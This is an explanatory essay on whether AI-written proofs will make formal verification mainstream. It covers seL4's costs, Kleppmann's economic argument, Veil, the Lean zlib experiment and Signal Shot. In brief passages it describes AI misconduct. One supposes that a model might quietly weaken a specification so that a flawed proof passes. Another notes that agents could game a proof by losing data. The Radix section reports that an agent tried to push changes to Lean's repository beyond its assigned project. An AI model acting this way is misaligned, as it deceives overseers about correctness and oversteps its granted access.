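# Verification practitioners' predictions that AI will make formal methods mainstream

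## What formal verification is and why it stayed rare

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or hardware design meets a written specification, with a machine checking every step of the proof. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA set out to verify an operating system, and after five person-years it had finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs. A few later teams did finish, but most software developers still rely on testing.

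Since 2025, several people who build or professionally use verification tools have predicted that AI will make formal verification common. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to bring it into the software mainstream "in the foreseeable future". Other practitioners expect proofs to become cheap but doubt that much else will follow. Some people who work on AI safety hope for much more than either group. Judging between these views requires knowing what made verification expensive and which part of that expense a language model removes.

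### One small program

The verification company Galois has a usable example on its introductory page, Galois' *formal methods*. A nuclear reactor needs a component that shuts it down when the temperature leaves the safe range. Part of that component is a function in the programming language C:

```c
bool is_valid_temperature_range(int temperature) {
    return (temperature < 2200);
}
```

This is the implementation. The specification is a separate text, here a contract with two clauses: the result must be true for every temperature below 2200, and false for every temperature of 2200 or more. For a function this small, the specification nearly repeats the implementation, but in bigger programs the two differ more. A sorting routine can run to pages, while its specification fits in a sentence (the output is in order and has the same elements as the input).

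The proof has two cases. If a whole number t is below 2200, the comparison in the code comes out true, as the first clause requires. Otherwise, the comparison comes out false, as the second clause requires. Every t falls into one of these cases, so the two short arguments cover all 4.3 billion values that a 32-bit integer can take. A tester could run all of those values, but adding a second input of the same kind would raise the number of combinations to 18 billion billion.

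The checker is a program that reads the proof and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a short, fixed list of logical rules. The result does not depend on who found the proof, or how. If the programmer had typed "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", the function would return true at exactly 2200, where the contract requires false. Tests at 2000 and 2500 would still pass, but the checker would reject any proof that the function meets the contract.

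### Solvers and proof assistants

Today a tool would do that proof instead of a person. It would turn the code and the contract into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that automatically determines whether formulas of certain restricted kinds can be satisfied. The solver searches for a temperature that breaks the contract. If it can show that none exists, the contract holds; if the programmer made the slip above, it returns the number 2200. Beyond the code itself, a person has to write only the two clauses of the contract.

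This convenience requires a restricted logic. Mike Dodds explains in Galois' 2025 essay *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that the narrower the mathematics, the easier it is to automate. Within their limits, SMT solvers are predictable enough that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs them a billion times a day to check who may read customers' stored data. Trouble usually starts with loops. Suppose the reactor software goes through a list of readings and keeps the highest. No tool can try lists of every length, so the proof needs an inductive invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Here, the invariant is that the stored value is at least as large as every reading so far. Sometimes a tool can guess the invariant. Byron Cook, who leads this work at AWS, explained in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*,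 that his company proves the opening handshake of its encryption software fully automatically, because loops in cryptographic code tend to be simple and fairly crude guesses succeed.

For an operating system or a compiler, the guesses are no longer enough, and people turn to interactive theorem proving. They write the proof themselves in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The assistant fills in some routine steps, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks everything. Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, including Fermat's Last Theorem, but using them takes far more human effort and skill. Kathleen Fisher, who ran a US military research programme on unhackable vehicles, spoke on the same podcast of "PhD-level smarts". Dodds once joked that "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students" was the field's dominant method.

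### What seL4 cost

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as specified. Given some assumptions about the compiler and hardware, seL4 cannot crash or enter an endless loop, whatever a program running on it does.

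The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann's summary of these figures has become a convenient measure of how much work verification used to take. Each line of code needed 23 lines of proof and, at some 220 working days a year, half a person-day of work. Designing and writing the kernel, including a prototype, had taken 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about nine times as much work.

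These ratios are a little rough. The team's own page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, notes that the 2009 proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up code, so the ratio for the 7,500 lines it covered is closer to 27. But nine of the twenty person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected a second, similar kernel to need only six person-years. That would be about a seventh of a day per line, which is still a lot for code that a programmer may have typed in a minute.

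Most of the labour went into invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first and harder stage of the proof. The team proved more than 150 of them, and had to show that each still held after every kernel operation. For example, if the kernel keeps its waiting programs in a linked list, one must show that the functions that edit the list leave it intact and that no other function accidentally overwrites a link.

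This also made changes laborious, and the size of a change did not predict how much work it would take. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to re-verify. A faster mechanism for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verifying it took about a person-year. The proof work has also continued. By 2015 the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines, and Proofcraft (2026), the company that now maintains the proofs, did not finish the last of the kernel's main security proofs for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor design, until August 2026.

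The money paid for a proof that turned up 144 defects in the C code, many of them typing errors, beyond the 16 that testing and everyday use had found before verification of that code began in earnest. Fisher described a trial in which the programme put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and let a team of hackers run whatever they liked in the compartment for the camera. With two test pilots on board and the aircraft in flight, the hackers crashed the camera software repeatedly, but the pilots could not tell.

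There are a few other successes of this size. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, in Rocq, that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first large verified programs. According to the seL4 project's page on its own proofs, researchers tested CompCert on random programs for six CPU-years and found no case of wrong output code, which was true of no other compiler they tested. Verified cryptographic code now runs inside the Linux kernel, as Tolmach and Klaus note in *The proof is in the spec* (2026).

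For software that needs certification at a high security level, proof was arguably never too expensive. A 2016 post on an seL4 developer's blog, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, put the cost of the whole seL4 kernel at under $400 per line, excluding one-off tools. That is two to three times the cost of a comparable unverified kernel, but less than conventional certification, for which the seL4 team has given rules of thumb of both $1,000 and $10,000 per line. But hardly any software is certified at that level. For the rest, Kleppmann argues, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent, and much of the cost of bugs falls on users rather than the developer. He also makes what he calls a wild guess that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

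### What a language model adds

A language model can reduce the work of writing proofs, the most laborious part of formal verification. In his 2025 experiment, Dodds had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, formalize one of his old research papers in Lean. The agent drafted a proof, ran Lean on it, read the error messages, worked out what might be wrong and tried again. After several rounds, the proof was often correct.

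For the temperature function, the loop would start with the model submitting a proof that covers only temperatures below 2200. The checker would reject it and report that the case t ≥ 2200 is still unproved. The model would then add the missing argument, and the checker would accept the proof.

A model's wrong guesses do little harm in proof writing because the checker rejects a bad proof within seconds or minutes, and nobody has to read it. When a model makes a mistake in ordinary code, the mistake stays in the program until a person or a test catches it. Kleppmann concludes that it does no harm if the model hallucinates a proof, though this assumes the checker is sound. A valid proof also doesn't have to be elegant, since one forty times longer than an expert's establishes the same theorem. Lean's strictness, which people find tiresome, is an advantage for a program that can keep processing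 error messages for hours.

A rejection does not show whether the proof is bad or the theorem is false, so with the "less than or equal to" slip in the code, a model could keep trying forever to prove something false. Dodds often saw the agent get stuck repeating much the same failed approach. Conceptual mistakes in the definitions were rarer but worse, because they produced no error. He thought the project probably took longer than it would have by hand.

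That was in 2025. In July 2026, Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, described agents that used a loop of this kind to write and verify security software, including the TLS 1.3 encryption protocol. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a specially trained model, combined with Isabelle's own automation to repair steps the prover had rejected, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, presented more than three million lines of Lean for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, fifteen times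 the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty because machine-written proofs are wordy, but no team of graduate students could have written that much by hand.

### Two gaps

A checked proof shows that a mathematical model of the code meets a specification. The proof can still fall short in two ways, which Tolmach and Klaus of the company Runtime Verification describe as "the model is not the code" and "the spec is not the intent".

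The first gap lies between the mathematical model and the code that runs, which can break a specification that the model meets. The 2009 seL4 proof stopped at the C source, so a compiler bug could still have made the compiled program violate the specification. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. CompCert closes the same gap by verifying the compiler, although Fisher recalled that its first version relied on wrong assumptions about the parser, which reads the source text. Anthropic's proofs start from compiled programs but, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they hold for a modelled processor and a modelled Linux, with inputs under 64 megabytes. The gap gets much wider when a language model also writes the mathematical model.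 Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude's model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself, because it was essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd implements.

The second gap is between the specification and what people need. The reactor contract has no lower limit, so if a broken sensor reports minus 500, the answer is "true" and the reactor keeps running, even though the proof is flawless. In the version with the slip in the code, a model under pressure to deliver a proof could change 2200 to 2201 in the contract, and everything would check. Klein and colleagues conceded the point in 2009, writing that their proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects". They argued in defence that the specification is much shorter than the code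 and easier to think about. It took four person-months to write, compared with twenty person-years for the proof, though the first stage of proving then forced about 300 changes to the specification. Practitioners disagree about whether other software can get specifications as good as that.

Readers can miss both gaps when software is called "formally verified", so Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to drop the phrase and name the property they proved. Anthropic's libraries, for instance, do not crash when a program enters them at the 239 points covered, but they may still compute the wrong answer.

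### Three meanings of "mainstream"

Keles also holds that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, eleven months after Kleppmann predicted that it would. He cites many new companies, the Anthropic project and prominent people in software who now talk about formal verification, including the creator of Claude Code and the chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel. Kleppmann's prediction, however, was about ordinary software engineers. By the loosest definition, formal methods became mainstream decades ago. Fisher counts Java's type checker, which stops a programmer from adding a number to a function, as a formal method, and millions of people use it without thinking about it.

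Leaving type checkers aside, forecasters use "mainstream" in three senses. The least demanding is proofs hidden inside products. AWS, for example, has proved the correctness of the program that decides whether a request may access a customer's data. That program runs over a billion times a second, and customers don't need to know the proof exists. A few specialists at a large company can do this, and those at AWS did it before language models could help.

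The next sense is that verified components become standard parts. A developer who needs an encryption library, a compiler or a kernel routinely picks a proved one, much as one buys a certified circuit breaker. The developer has to know that the part exists and what its proof covers, but never writes a proof. Cryptography has come some way towards this, but operating systems and compilers mostly have not, despite the verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert.

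The most demanding sense of "mainstream" is everyday use by ordinary developers. The programmer of the temperature monitor would write the contract, or at least read and approve one that a model had drafted, and would run the prover as routinely as the tests. Contract tools for C that work this way have existed for years. When Kleppmann made his prediction in December 2025, few engineers in industry used formal methods at all, even among those who build medical devices and aircraft.

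## Martin Kleppmann: cheaper proofs will bring verification to ordinary software

Martin Kleppmann, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studies distributed systems, which are programs that run on many computers at once. His December 2025 forecast has three premises: proofs are about to become vastly cheaper, AI-written code creates a need for them, and strict checking makes up for the unreliability of the language models that write the proofs.

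Kleppmann based his cost forecast on the fact that coding assistants in late 2025 could already write decent proofs if a specialist guided them. He expected the whole process to become automatic "in the next few years". He didn't say when verification would be widely used, so that part of the forecast is hard to check.

Code review creates the need for verification. In the newsletter announcing his post *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann points out that programmers save little time overall if they have to check AI-written code carefully by hand. With proofs, a programmer would state the properties the code must have, let the language model write both the code and the proof, and never read the code, just as hardly anyone reads the machine code a compiler produces.

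Because proofs are strictly checked, they could become cheap before language models become reliable. Checking does not help with specifications, and Kleppmann expects these to become the hard part of the work. He says that writing a specification is still far quicker than writing a proof, and that language models could help by translating between English and logic. Some meaning might be lost in translation, but he considers that risk manageable. He suspects that the limit will soon be culture, because engineers will need time to notice that formal methods have become practical.

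### When a proof pays for itself

Kleppmann's economic argument fits into an inequality. A developer should verify a piece of software when

S + P + U < B

where S is the cost of the specification, P the cost of the proof, U the cost of keeping both up to date as the software changes, and B the cost of the bugs that verification would prevent. Because much of B falls on users, developers verify less than users would like. Cheap proofs shrink P and much of U. AI-written code adds something on the right-hand side, namely the hours of review that a proof makes unnecessary.

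Take a hypothetical component of 10,000 lines. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, its proof costs 5,000 person-days, and let the specification cost another 200. Now suppose that proof becomes 100 times cheaper and specification does not. Leaving upkeep aside, the costs in person-days are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 5,000 | 50 |
| Specification | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 5,200 | 250 |
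| Specification's share | 4% | 80% |

The total work falls about 21-fold. If bugs in this component would take up 1,000 person-days of its developer's time, verifying it used to take more work than it saved and now takes far less, so Kleppmann's conclusion holds even though the specification takes as much work as before. But eliminating the remaining proof work would save only another 50 days, while halving the specification work would save 100.

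Maintenance costs should fall too, as long as most maintenance is proof repair. The seL4 team spent a person-year re-verifying one small change. At the new rate, that work would come to about two days.

If a reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, skipping one pass through the component saves 12 or 13 days, much less than the 50 days the proof takes. While proofs take this long, AI-written code strengthens the case for them mainly because reviewers miss bugs.

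### Programs that nobody has specified

The example assumes that 200 days is enough to write a good specification. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS who has worked on its databases and now works on AI agents, doubts that most software will ever have a formal one. His *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* (Brooker, 2025), published eight days after Kleppmann's post, agrees that programming is turning into specification but predicts that people will write most specifications in ordinary language. Brooker argues that they always have. A customer asks for a daily average, the programmer asks whether that means the mean or the median, and after enough such exchanges the program is right. Language models let people have these exchanges with a computer too.

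Paxos is a classic protocol by which servers agree on a value even if some of them fail. Brooker has traced a common bug in Paxos implementations to ambiguous wording in a well-known description of the protocol. He expects engineers to keep using formal tools for such cases, but he thinks that for most programs the exact result doesn't matter very much.

Five months later, Brooker (2026), in *Agentic software development hypothesis*, proposed that any coding task with a complete specification will become trivial. He immediately listed the objection that few meaningful tasks have one. If both statements are true, somebody will have to specify a lot of software before it can benefit from cheap proofs.

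Ilya Sergey, who builds verification tools at the National University of Singapore, worries about the specifications that language models write. He thinks people are still better at this than machines, but reading formal specifications fluently takes considerable training, which has helped keep formal methods out of the mainstream. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Sergey, 2026) gives the example of a sorting routine. A language model might require that the output be in order and contain every element of the input. That looks fine but allows extra elements, so a program given an empty list could return a list containing a zero and still satisfy the specification.

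Sergey's group catches such mistakes without proving anything. They take an input with a known right answer, generate random wrong answers and see whether the specification accepts any of them. This helped them find that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation were too weak. Researchers relied on these specifications to measure progress, so Kleppmann's "manageable risk" looks optimistic if nobody checks the translation. But the check takes little effort and is largely automatic, which is roughly what managing the risk would require.

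### Why distributed systems are a likely early user

Verification is unusually likely to be worth its cost in Kleppmann's own field, distributed systems, partly because testing works so badly there. If three machines each carry out ten steps, the steps can interleave in about 5.5 trillion orders, even if no machine crashes and no message goes missing. A bug may appear in only a handful of those orders.

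Sergey's example is FloodSet, a protocol that lets a group of machines, or nodes, agree on one value. In each round, every node sends all the values it has to every other node. After the last round, each node picks the smallest value it has. If no node crashes, one round is enough. But if nodes A, B and C start with 1, 2 and 3, and A crashes after sending its value to B but before sending it to C, then after one round B would pick 1 and C would pick 2. A second round fixes this because B sends the 1 to C. In general, if up to t nodes can crash, t + 1 rounds are enough, because at least one round must be free of crashes, and after that round all the remaining nodes have the same values.

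The requirement that no two surviving nodes choose different values fits on one line. The protocol is also short. Sergey estimates that protocol descriptions are ten to a hundred times smaller than the programs that implement them. So S is low, and B can be very high if a database relies on the protocol to avoid losing its customers' data.

Many engineers in this field already write formal specifications, usually in TLA+, a mathematical language designed by Leslie Lamport. They seldom prove anything about these specifications and instead run a model checker, a program that explores every state the design can reach with a small, fixed number of nodes. Model checkers are excellent at finding bugs, but finding none with three nodes does not rule out a bug with five.

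### Veil

Sergey's group built Veil, a protocol verifier that runs inside Lean, to cover both kinds of work. Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues presented it in *Veil* (2025). The user describes the protocol's state, the actions that can change it and the properties that must always hold. Veil then checks that each property is true at the start and that no action can break it. If these checks succeed, the properties hold for any number of nodes.

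One of their examples is a locking protocol in which nodes pass around a token, and only the node with the token may enter a protected section of code. Two nodes must never be inside together, but this property can't be proved step by step on its own. If two nodes both had a token and one was inside, the property would still hold, but the other node could then enter and break it. The protocol never lets two nodes have the token at once, but someone has to give Veil that fact, and it also needs a proof. The paper's final list has ten properties. Each has to be checked for the starting state and for each of five possible actions, which makes 60 checks.

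Veil sends each check to an SMT solver, normally with a five-second limit. If the solver fails, the user can write the proof by hand in Lean. Pîrlea and colleagues tested Veil on 16 protocols, including two versions of Paxos. It verified all of them without handwritten proofs, 14 in under 15 seconds.

Rabia, a protocol that keeps copies of a service in agreement, shows why it is useful to do a whole proof in one tool. Its designers checked some invariants automatically in a verifier called Ivy, then copied them into Rocq as assumptions and proved further properties from them. When Pîrlea and colleagues moved everything into Veil, Lean rejected a step because one of the invariants in Rocq did not match the one Ivy had checked. Part of the published proof had therefore rested on a statement that no machine had verified. Pîrlea and colleagues reported no bug in the protocol itself and went on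 to prove all the further properties.

In these experiments people supplied the invariants, 185 properties in all. Veil has since added a way to infer invariants with AI. According to *Veil*, a page on the website of the proof assistant Lean, the general method is to work from counterexamples. Each counterexample is a state that the current properties fail to exclude, and it suggests what to add. Sergey demonstrated the newer version in February 2026 on FloodSet, a textbook protocol, so the demonstration shows little about how well inference works on a new design.

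Other results from 2026 suggest that new designs are much harder. According to *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, running GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, produced verified systems for only two of seven specifications of distributed databases. SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, published results from a benchmark in which language models write TLA+ models of real systems. The language models' syntax was nearly perfect, but the leading language models averaged about 46% on matching the real system's behaviour and 41% on invariants. They tended to describe the textbook protocol rather than the real system, as Claude did with Etcd. Stronger language models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date, but the mistake is still worth checking for.

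### Proof or model checking

Language models do far better when a person supplies the invariant. In *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026), Will Schultz describes an experiment with a 12-part invariant from earlier research on Raft, another widely used agreement protocol. TLA+'s own proof system could not verify the invariant automatically, so he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that every action preserves each part. Claude needed at most 30 to 40 minutes per part and almost no help, and the proof file grew from 296 lines to about 1,720. Schultz says such a proof used to take a very capable graduate student months. He also notes that Raft is one of the best-studied protocols and that other proofs of it are online.

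Schultz was impressed but did not change his mind about proofs. He still prefers model checking for practical engineering, because it gives most of the benefit and is easy to rerun after a change. He also doubts that anyone will ever be able to prove properties of running systems, or care to. His doubt that it can be done already looks too strong after Anthropic's October proofs about compiled libraries, though those proofs were about not crashing, a much simpler property than agreement among servers.

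Four months after Schultz, Andrew Helwer, who has written a guide to building a TLA+ model checker, came to a different view in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026). He writes that model checking used to offer perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. After the summer's "fairly astonishing" progress in automated proving, he thinks that advantage may be gone. Proofs about systems are long and tedious but rarely deep, and an engineer can now pay a company for a decent chance of getting one. Helwer expects a split between formal proofs of designs and tests that run the real program in a fully controlled, repeatable simulation to check that it matches the design. His view supports Kleppmann's claim about cost, but gives less support to Kleppmann's picture of code that nobody needs to examine.

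Inside companies, the clearest time savings so far have been in writing specifications, an effort assumed to stay constant in the example of the hypothetical component. *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling* (Huang, 2025) has a slide titled "Cost of Formal Methods Trending Zero". Cheng Huang's first production specification took him a month. A colleague at Microsoft's Azure Storage wrote hers in five hours with AI help, having only watched Lamport's training videos. The storage team also had AI derive a specification from its existing code and found a potential data-loss bug that reviews and extensive testing had missed. An outgoing Paxos leader could send a deletion while the new leader was adding a reference to the same data.

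Murat Demirbas of MongoDB Research saw something similar when he taught TLA+ to the company's engineers twice. The first workshop had a day and a half of instruction, and only one or two people went on to build models. The second, in May 2026, had under two hours of instruction plus Claude Code, and almost everyone started modelling, mostly on their current projects. In *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026), he writes that AI makes formal methods "not only necessary, but also more feasible and easier". But in *Thinking in TLA+* (2026), he argues that although syntax is no longer the obstacle, engineers still need "modeling judgment", the skill of knowing what to leave out.

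The feedback from the workshop fits Kleppmann's guess about culture. Attendees rated it five out of five, and their most common suggestions were about how to get colleagues who aren't in the habit of using TLA+ to start. None of this is proof, and the numbers are small; Demirbas now sees a path to "100 true fans" of TLA+.

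## Leonardo de Moura and the Lean FRO: the core software stack will be rebuilt with proofs

Kleppmann expects ordinary programmers to take up proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, predicts that people will rebuild the critical software stack beneath their programs, layer by layer, with proofs built in. He made this prediction in his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*

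De Moura divides the work into two phases. In the first, which he says has begun, people and AI use Lean to verify existing code. In the second, they write replacements in Lean. His targets are cryptography, because everything else relies on it, then core libraries such as those for compression, storage engines such as SQLite (the small database in every smartphone), parsers, network protocols and compilers. Verification would become mainstream in the sense that developers would choose these verified components the way they now choose open-source libraries.

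De Moura writes that the question is when this will happen, not whether, but he gives no date. In The Peterman Pod's *Creator of Lean* episode in August 2026, the host asked him to look three to five years ahead. He said that costs would fall and that languages like Lean and Rocq would become more mainstream. When the host mentioned people who call this the decade of formal verification, he said "for sure" and turned to the problem of making Lean scale. The host supplied both time frames, so it is hard to say when the forecast would be late.

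De Moura also has a stake in this prediction. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) introduces him as a vice-president at AWS and chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean. The FRO's largest donations have come from AWS, and de Moura told the Peterman Pod that he was "completely biased" about Lean's competitors. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca) names Sebastian Ullrich, who founded the FRO with de Moura, among the key people at &Truth, a new company that plans to use Lean to prove AI-written software correct. De Moura writes, however, that the mission will still have succeeded if something better than Lean comes along.

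### The zlib experiment

His main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO. Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a compression library written in C and embedded in countless programs, to Lean. The work had four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
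3. Claude proved several properties of it, above all that decompression undoes compression.
4. Claude started on a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when the essay came out.

In ordinary notation, the main theorem is

decompress(compress(*d*, *level*)) = ok *d*

for every compression level and every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes). The "ok" means that the decompressor finishes without an error.

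The 1 GiB limit comes from Lean's requirement that a function eventually stop, and has nothing to do with compression. A common way to guarantee this is to give the function a counter, known as fuel, that goes down with every step. Claude picked a size for which it could prove that the fuel would not run out. De Moura expected such leftovers to disappear, and by June, when Ullrich showed the theorem in slides on Lean's website, the caller could choose the maximum output size and the theorem held for any data up to that size. A decompressor needs a limit of this kind anyway, because a tiny malicious file can unpack into an enormous one.

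De Moura writes that Claude had minimal human guidance, no special tools and no special training in theorem proving. He said in the interview that Morrison had written a "very complicated prompt" and that the job took a week. Morrison helped develop `grind`, one of Lean's main tools for automating proofs. So the experiment shows how little work a Lean expert now has to do, but it's weaker evidence about what a programmer who has never used Lean could do.

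As part of a PhD, Senjak (2018) had already written a Deflate compressor in Rocq and proved the same theorem, that decompression undoes compression.

### What a round trip does not prove

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressor makes files smaller or that other zlib programs can read its output. The theorem would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, or both flipped every bit, because every file would still come back intact. The test suite rules out such behavior, but only on the files it contains. De Moura writes that passing these tests confirmed that the two versions behave the same, but the tests can't confirm this for other files.

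The theorem also covers only files that this compressor made, but a decompressor often has to open files from unknown sources. It applies only to the new Lean program, so the C library on people's phones is no more verified than before.

In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the Lean version, called lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation, then gave Claude the code without saying it was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code.

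They did find two bugs outside the verified code. The part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives has no theorems, and it accepts whatever size a file's header gives. A 156-byte archive whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program reads its input into a 23-byte space. That bug affected every version of Lean up to then. Proofs about Lean programs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

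Since then, AI agents have repeatedly optimized lean-zip, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, cites a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust. Other libraries are still faster, and lean-zip uses more memory. These results are measured rather than proved, but the measurements complement the proof. The proof would fail if an agent gained speed by losing data, and the file sizes would reveal whether it had satisfied the proof by leaving files uncompressed. Morrison, under the name kim-em, has also published *lean-zstd*, a Lean decompressor for the newer Zstandard format, with correctness proofs.

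### A small language in a weekend

Compilers are another of de Moura's targets. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that ten Claude agents built Radix, a small programming language inside Lean, in a single weekend. Each agent played a different expert. The one responsible for verification strategy, for example, was "Xavier Leroy", named after the computer scientist behind CompCert. The agents produced about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems, all with complete proofs, and de Moura wrote none of the code.

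The agents wrote 16 rules that define what Radix statements do. They proved that their interpreter follows these rules exactly, that a program started in the same state always gives the same result, and that five optimizations preserve what a program does. One optimization simplifies arithmetic. If *e* is a whole-number expression, the optimization can safely replace *e* + 0 with *e*, but not *e* × 0 with 0, because if *e* reads past the end of an array, the original program fails while the new one continues with a zero. De Moura's slides give this second replacement as a rewrite that the agents had to treat as unsound. Their main theorem would have allowed it, though, since it only requires the optimized program to run successfully whenever the original does.

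Radix is a long way from a production compiler. The sample program sorts ten numbers, and the agents could design the language to suit themselves, while CompCert's developers had to handle C as it is. The agents also avoided monadic code, the style Lean programs use to handle errors and changing state. De Moura attributes this to a lack of examples. One agent tried to push changes to Lean's own code repository, and failed only because he had given it access to Radix alone.

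### Signal Shot

The largest test of the first phase is Signal Shot, a joint effort by Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the Signal messaging app in Lean. The physicist Max Tegmark represents the foundation in the project. *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), by Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, describes the April announcement as a challenge to the community to verify both the protocol and the app.

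Signal's cryptographic code is in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean, where people write specifications and AI agents write the proofs. Microsoft already uses Aeneas on its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and its engineers don't have to write their Rust in any special way. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes the plan, which starts by proving, in parallel, that the protocols are secure against a modelled attacker and that individual functions compute what they should. After that, the project has to connect the protocols to the functions, and then deal with session management and with how the protocols work together.

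In April, much of this was still to do, and the slides included a request for help with specifications and proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, about earlier work on one new part of Signal, had called verification of the full codebase "still some distance away". A related project uses a different tool, Verus, and an undated count in the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* gives an idea of its starting point. Of 607 functions in a widely used cryptographic library, 84 had specifications, and 43 of those had full proofs.

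The proofs that Kohli and Chaudhuri presented in November cover Signal's cryptographic core, where a proof is most valuable, though the April goal also included the app. Large-scale proof writing was therefore possible within seven months of the announcement, which strengthens the case for de Moura's first phase. The proofs are weaker evidence for the second phase, because they are useful even if nobody replaces Signal's Rust code.

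### Is the platform now the bottleneck?

De Moura concluded from zlib that AI ability no longer holds back verified software. He thinks the constraint is now "platform readiness", meaning how much feedback the proof assistant gives, how good its automation is and how much proved mathematics it can draw on. This conclusion is convenient for him because he heads such a platform.

There is good evidence for part of this prediction. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), whose author has no role in Lean's development, describes a Zstandard decompressor written in July to try the idea out. Several models could prove properties of it, for example that every jump in a decoding table lands inside the table. They took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems about three real codebases, produced with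 almost no human work, along with real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems doesn't measure their strength, but finding the bugs was useful.

Lean itself had performance problems with software proofs. De Moura points out that mathematics tends to have short statements with deep proofs, while software has huge statements with shallow proofs, so the tool has to process a lot of material. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the difficulty to a tiny program. It reads a number *b*, sets *a* to *b*, and then repeats two instructions *n* times: double *a*, then subtract *b*. Each round gives 2*b* − *b* = *b*, so *a* always ends the round unchanged. This is easy to see, but in Lean's standard proof framework, the time to prove it grew faster than the length of the program.

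Ullrich concedes in his slides that generating the proof obligations for large programs "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants. The Lean FRO built a new framework, SymM, in which the time for Erbsen's program grows in proportion to the program's length, up to 1,000 rounds. Without SymM, Ullrich writes, verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow and painful.

But AI ability was still a limit. Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of the smart-contract language Move in Lean, which took 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months. Claude did the routine work, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies. The two limits are hard to separate. ImperialViolet's models had to rewrite some of the table-building code before they could prove anything about it, because Lean handles step-by-step code less well. A better model or a better version of Lean might have made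 the rewrite unnecessary.

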